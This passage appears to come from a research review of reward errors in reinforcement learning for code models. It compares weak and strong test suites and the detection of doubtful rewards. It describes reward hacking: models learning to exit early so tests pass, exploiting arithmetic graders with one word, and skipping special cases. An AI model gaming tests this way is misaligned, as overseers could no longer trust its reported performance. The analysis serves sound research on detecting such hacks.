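With the random KodCode problems, the reward quickly approached 1 and the model hardly changed. Ye and colleagues blame severe false positives. But a set of easy problems with perfect tests would produce the same curve. The filter removed easy problems as well as those with few tests, so it doesn't settle the question. (Ye and colleagues describe the filtered run as worse than no training, but their own table puts it slightly ahead.)

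Comparing the two filtered rows is more useful because they differ mainly in their tests. The new tests added 1.9 points on LiveCodeBench and 1.1 on average. Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on TACO with four Qwen models, and all four scored higher on LiveCodeBench with the new tests than with the original ones, by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

Themis builds these tests much as CodeContests+ does, then cuts each suite to about a fifth of its size to save computing time. It keeps the tests that expose mistakes in wrong programs, along with those that have the longest and shortest inputs. The wrong programs come from models of different sizes, which imitate programmers of different skill.

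When DeepSeek-R1 wrote the tests, the full suites caught 95.6% of wrong programs and the reduced ones 94.7%, compared with 89.3% for TACO's original tests. About 8% of problems got no usable tests. The figure for the reduced suites may be too high, because Ye and colleagues generated the programs for this check in the same way as those used to choose the tests. They don't report a true positive rate, so it's unclear how many correct programs the new tests reject. No run measured the effect of slow positives.

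### The same problems with weak and strong tests

The cleanest comparison changes only the tests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ten times on the same 250 MBPP problems, five times with the original tests (about 3 per problem) and five times with the extended tests from MBPP+ (about 105 per problem). Zhang specified the main analysis in advance and scored all the models with the extended tests.

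After 400 steps, the models trained with strong tests were ahead of those trained with weak tests by only 0.20 points on held-out problems, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The gap was this small even though about 15% of the programs rewarded under the weak tests failed the extended tests. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed the weak tests, every passing program failed the extended tests, so these programs received all of the positive advantage.

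Zhang examined 2,821 of those programs and found real mistakes in 47.6%. The others failed mostly because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions or time limits. The supposedly clean runs therefore also had reward errors, mainly false negatives, which could hide some of the benefit of stronger tests.

The share of doubtful rewards also stayed flat during training. In the simple model above, the ratio of wrong to correct accepted programs also stays constant. Zhang found the same wrong outputs in samples from the untrained models, which suggests that training preserved existing mistakes and didn't teach new ones. The share of doubtful rewards didn't grow in 800-step runs with two other small models, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise.

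It is easy to read too much into this result. The interval allows a loss of 0.74 points, which would be about a third of the improvement from training, since that was less than 3 points in total. The problems are also simple. On harder contest problems, Zhang and colleagues at Ant Group raised a 32-billion-parameter model's LiveCodeBench score by 2.4 points by training it with stronger tests.

### Mistakes that pay on many problems

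The results conflict less if one considers how many problems reward the same mistake. In the MBPP experiment, the weak tests missed different mistakes on different problems, and very few on most problems. General programming skill earns rewards across all the problems, unlike a mistake that passes on one and is usually no help on the next.

In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, one word or one kind of approximation earned a reward on every problem, so all the updates pushed the model in the same direction. The hacks in Anthropic's coding environments were similar, since a program that exits early can pass the tests for any problem.

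Skipping special cases and writing slow programs probably fall in between. A model can learn to do both across many problems, and weak contest tests often reward them. That would explain the sudden drop in the AceReason-Nemotron experiment, but nobody has yet shown it with measured error rates and repeated runs.

The claim that moderate error is harmless has reasonable support only for random errors, and even there, independent errors at a 10% rate lowered the MBPP score by about 4 points. A test suite that accepts 10% of wrong programs may not be safe, because it will accept the same programs again, and the share it accepts can rise as the model learns to write them.

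A developer can watch for this by running a stronger suite on some of the rewarded programs during training. In the arithmetic experiments, using a perfect grader for one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the runs that had stopped improving, but the runs that had collapsed needed it every second step.

Many of the weak suites can also be found before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Ranking the problems by this count closely matched where doubtful rewards later appeared, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About half of those rewards came from 18 of the 250 problems, though for some of those 18 it was the extended tests that needed repair.
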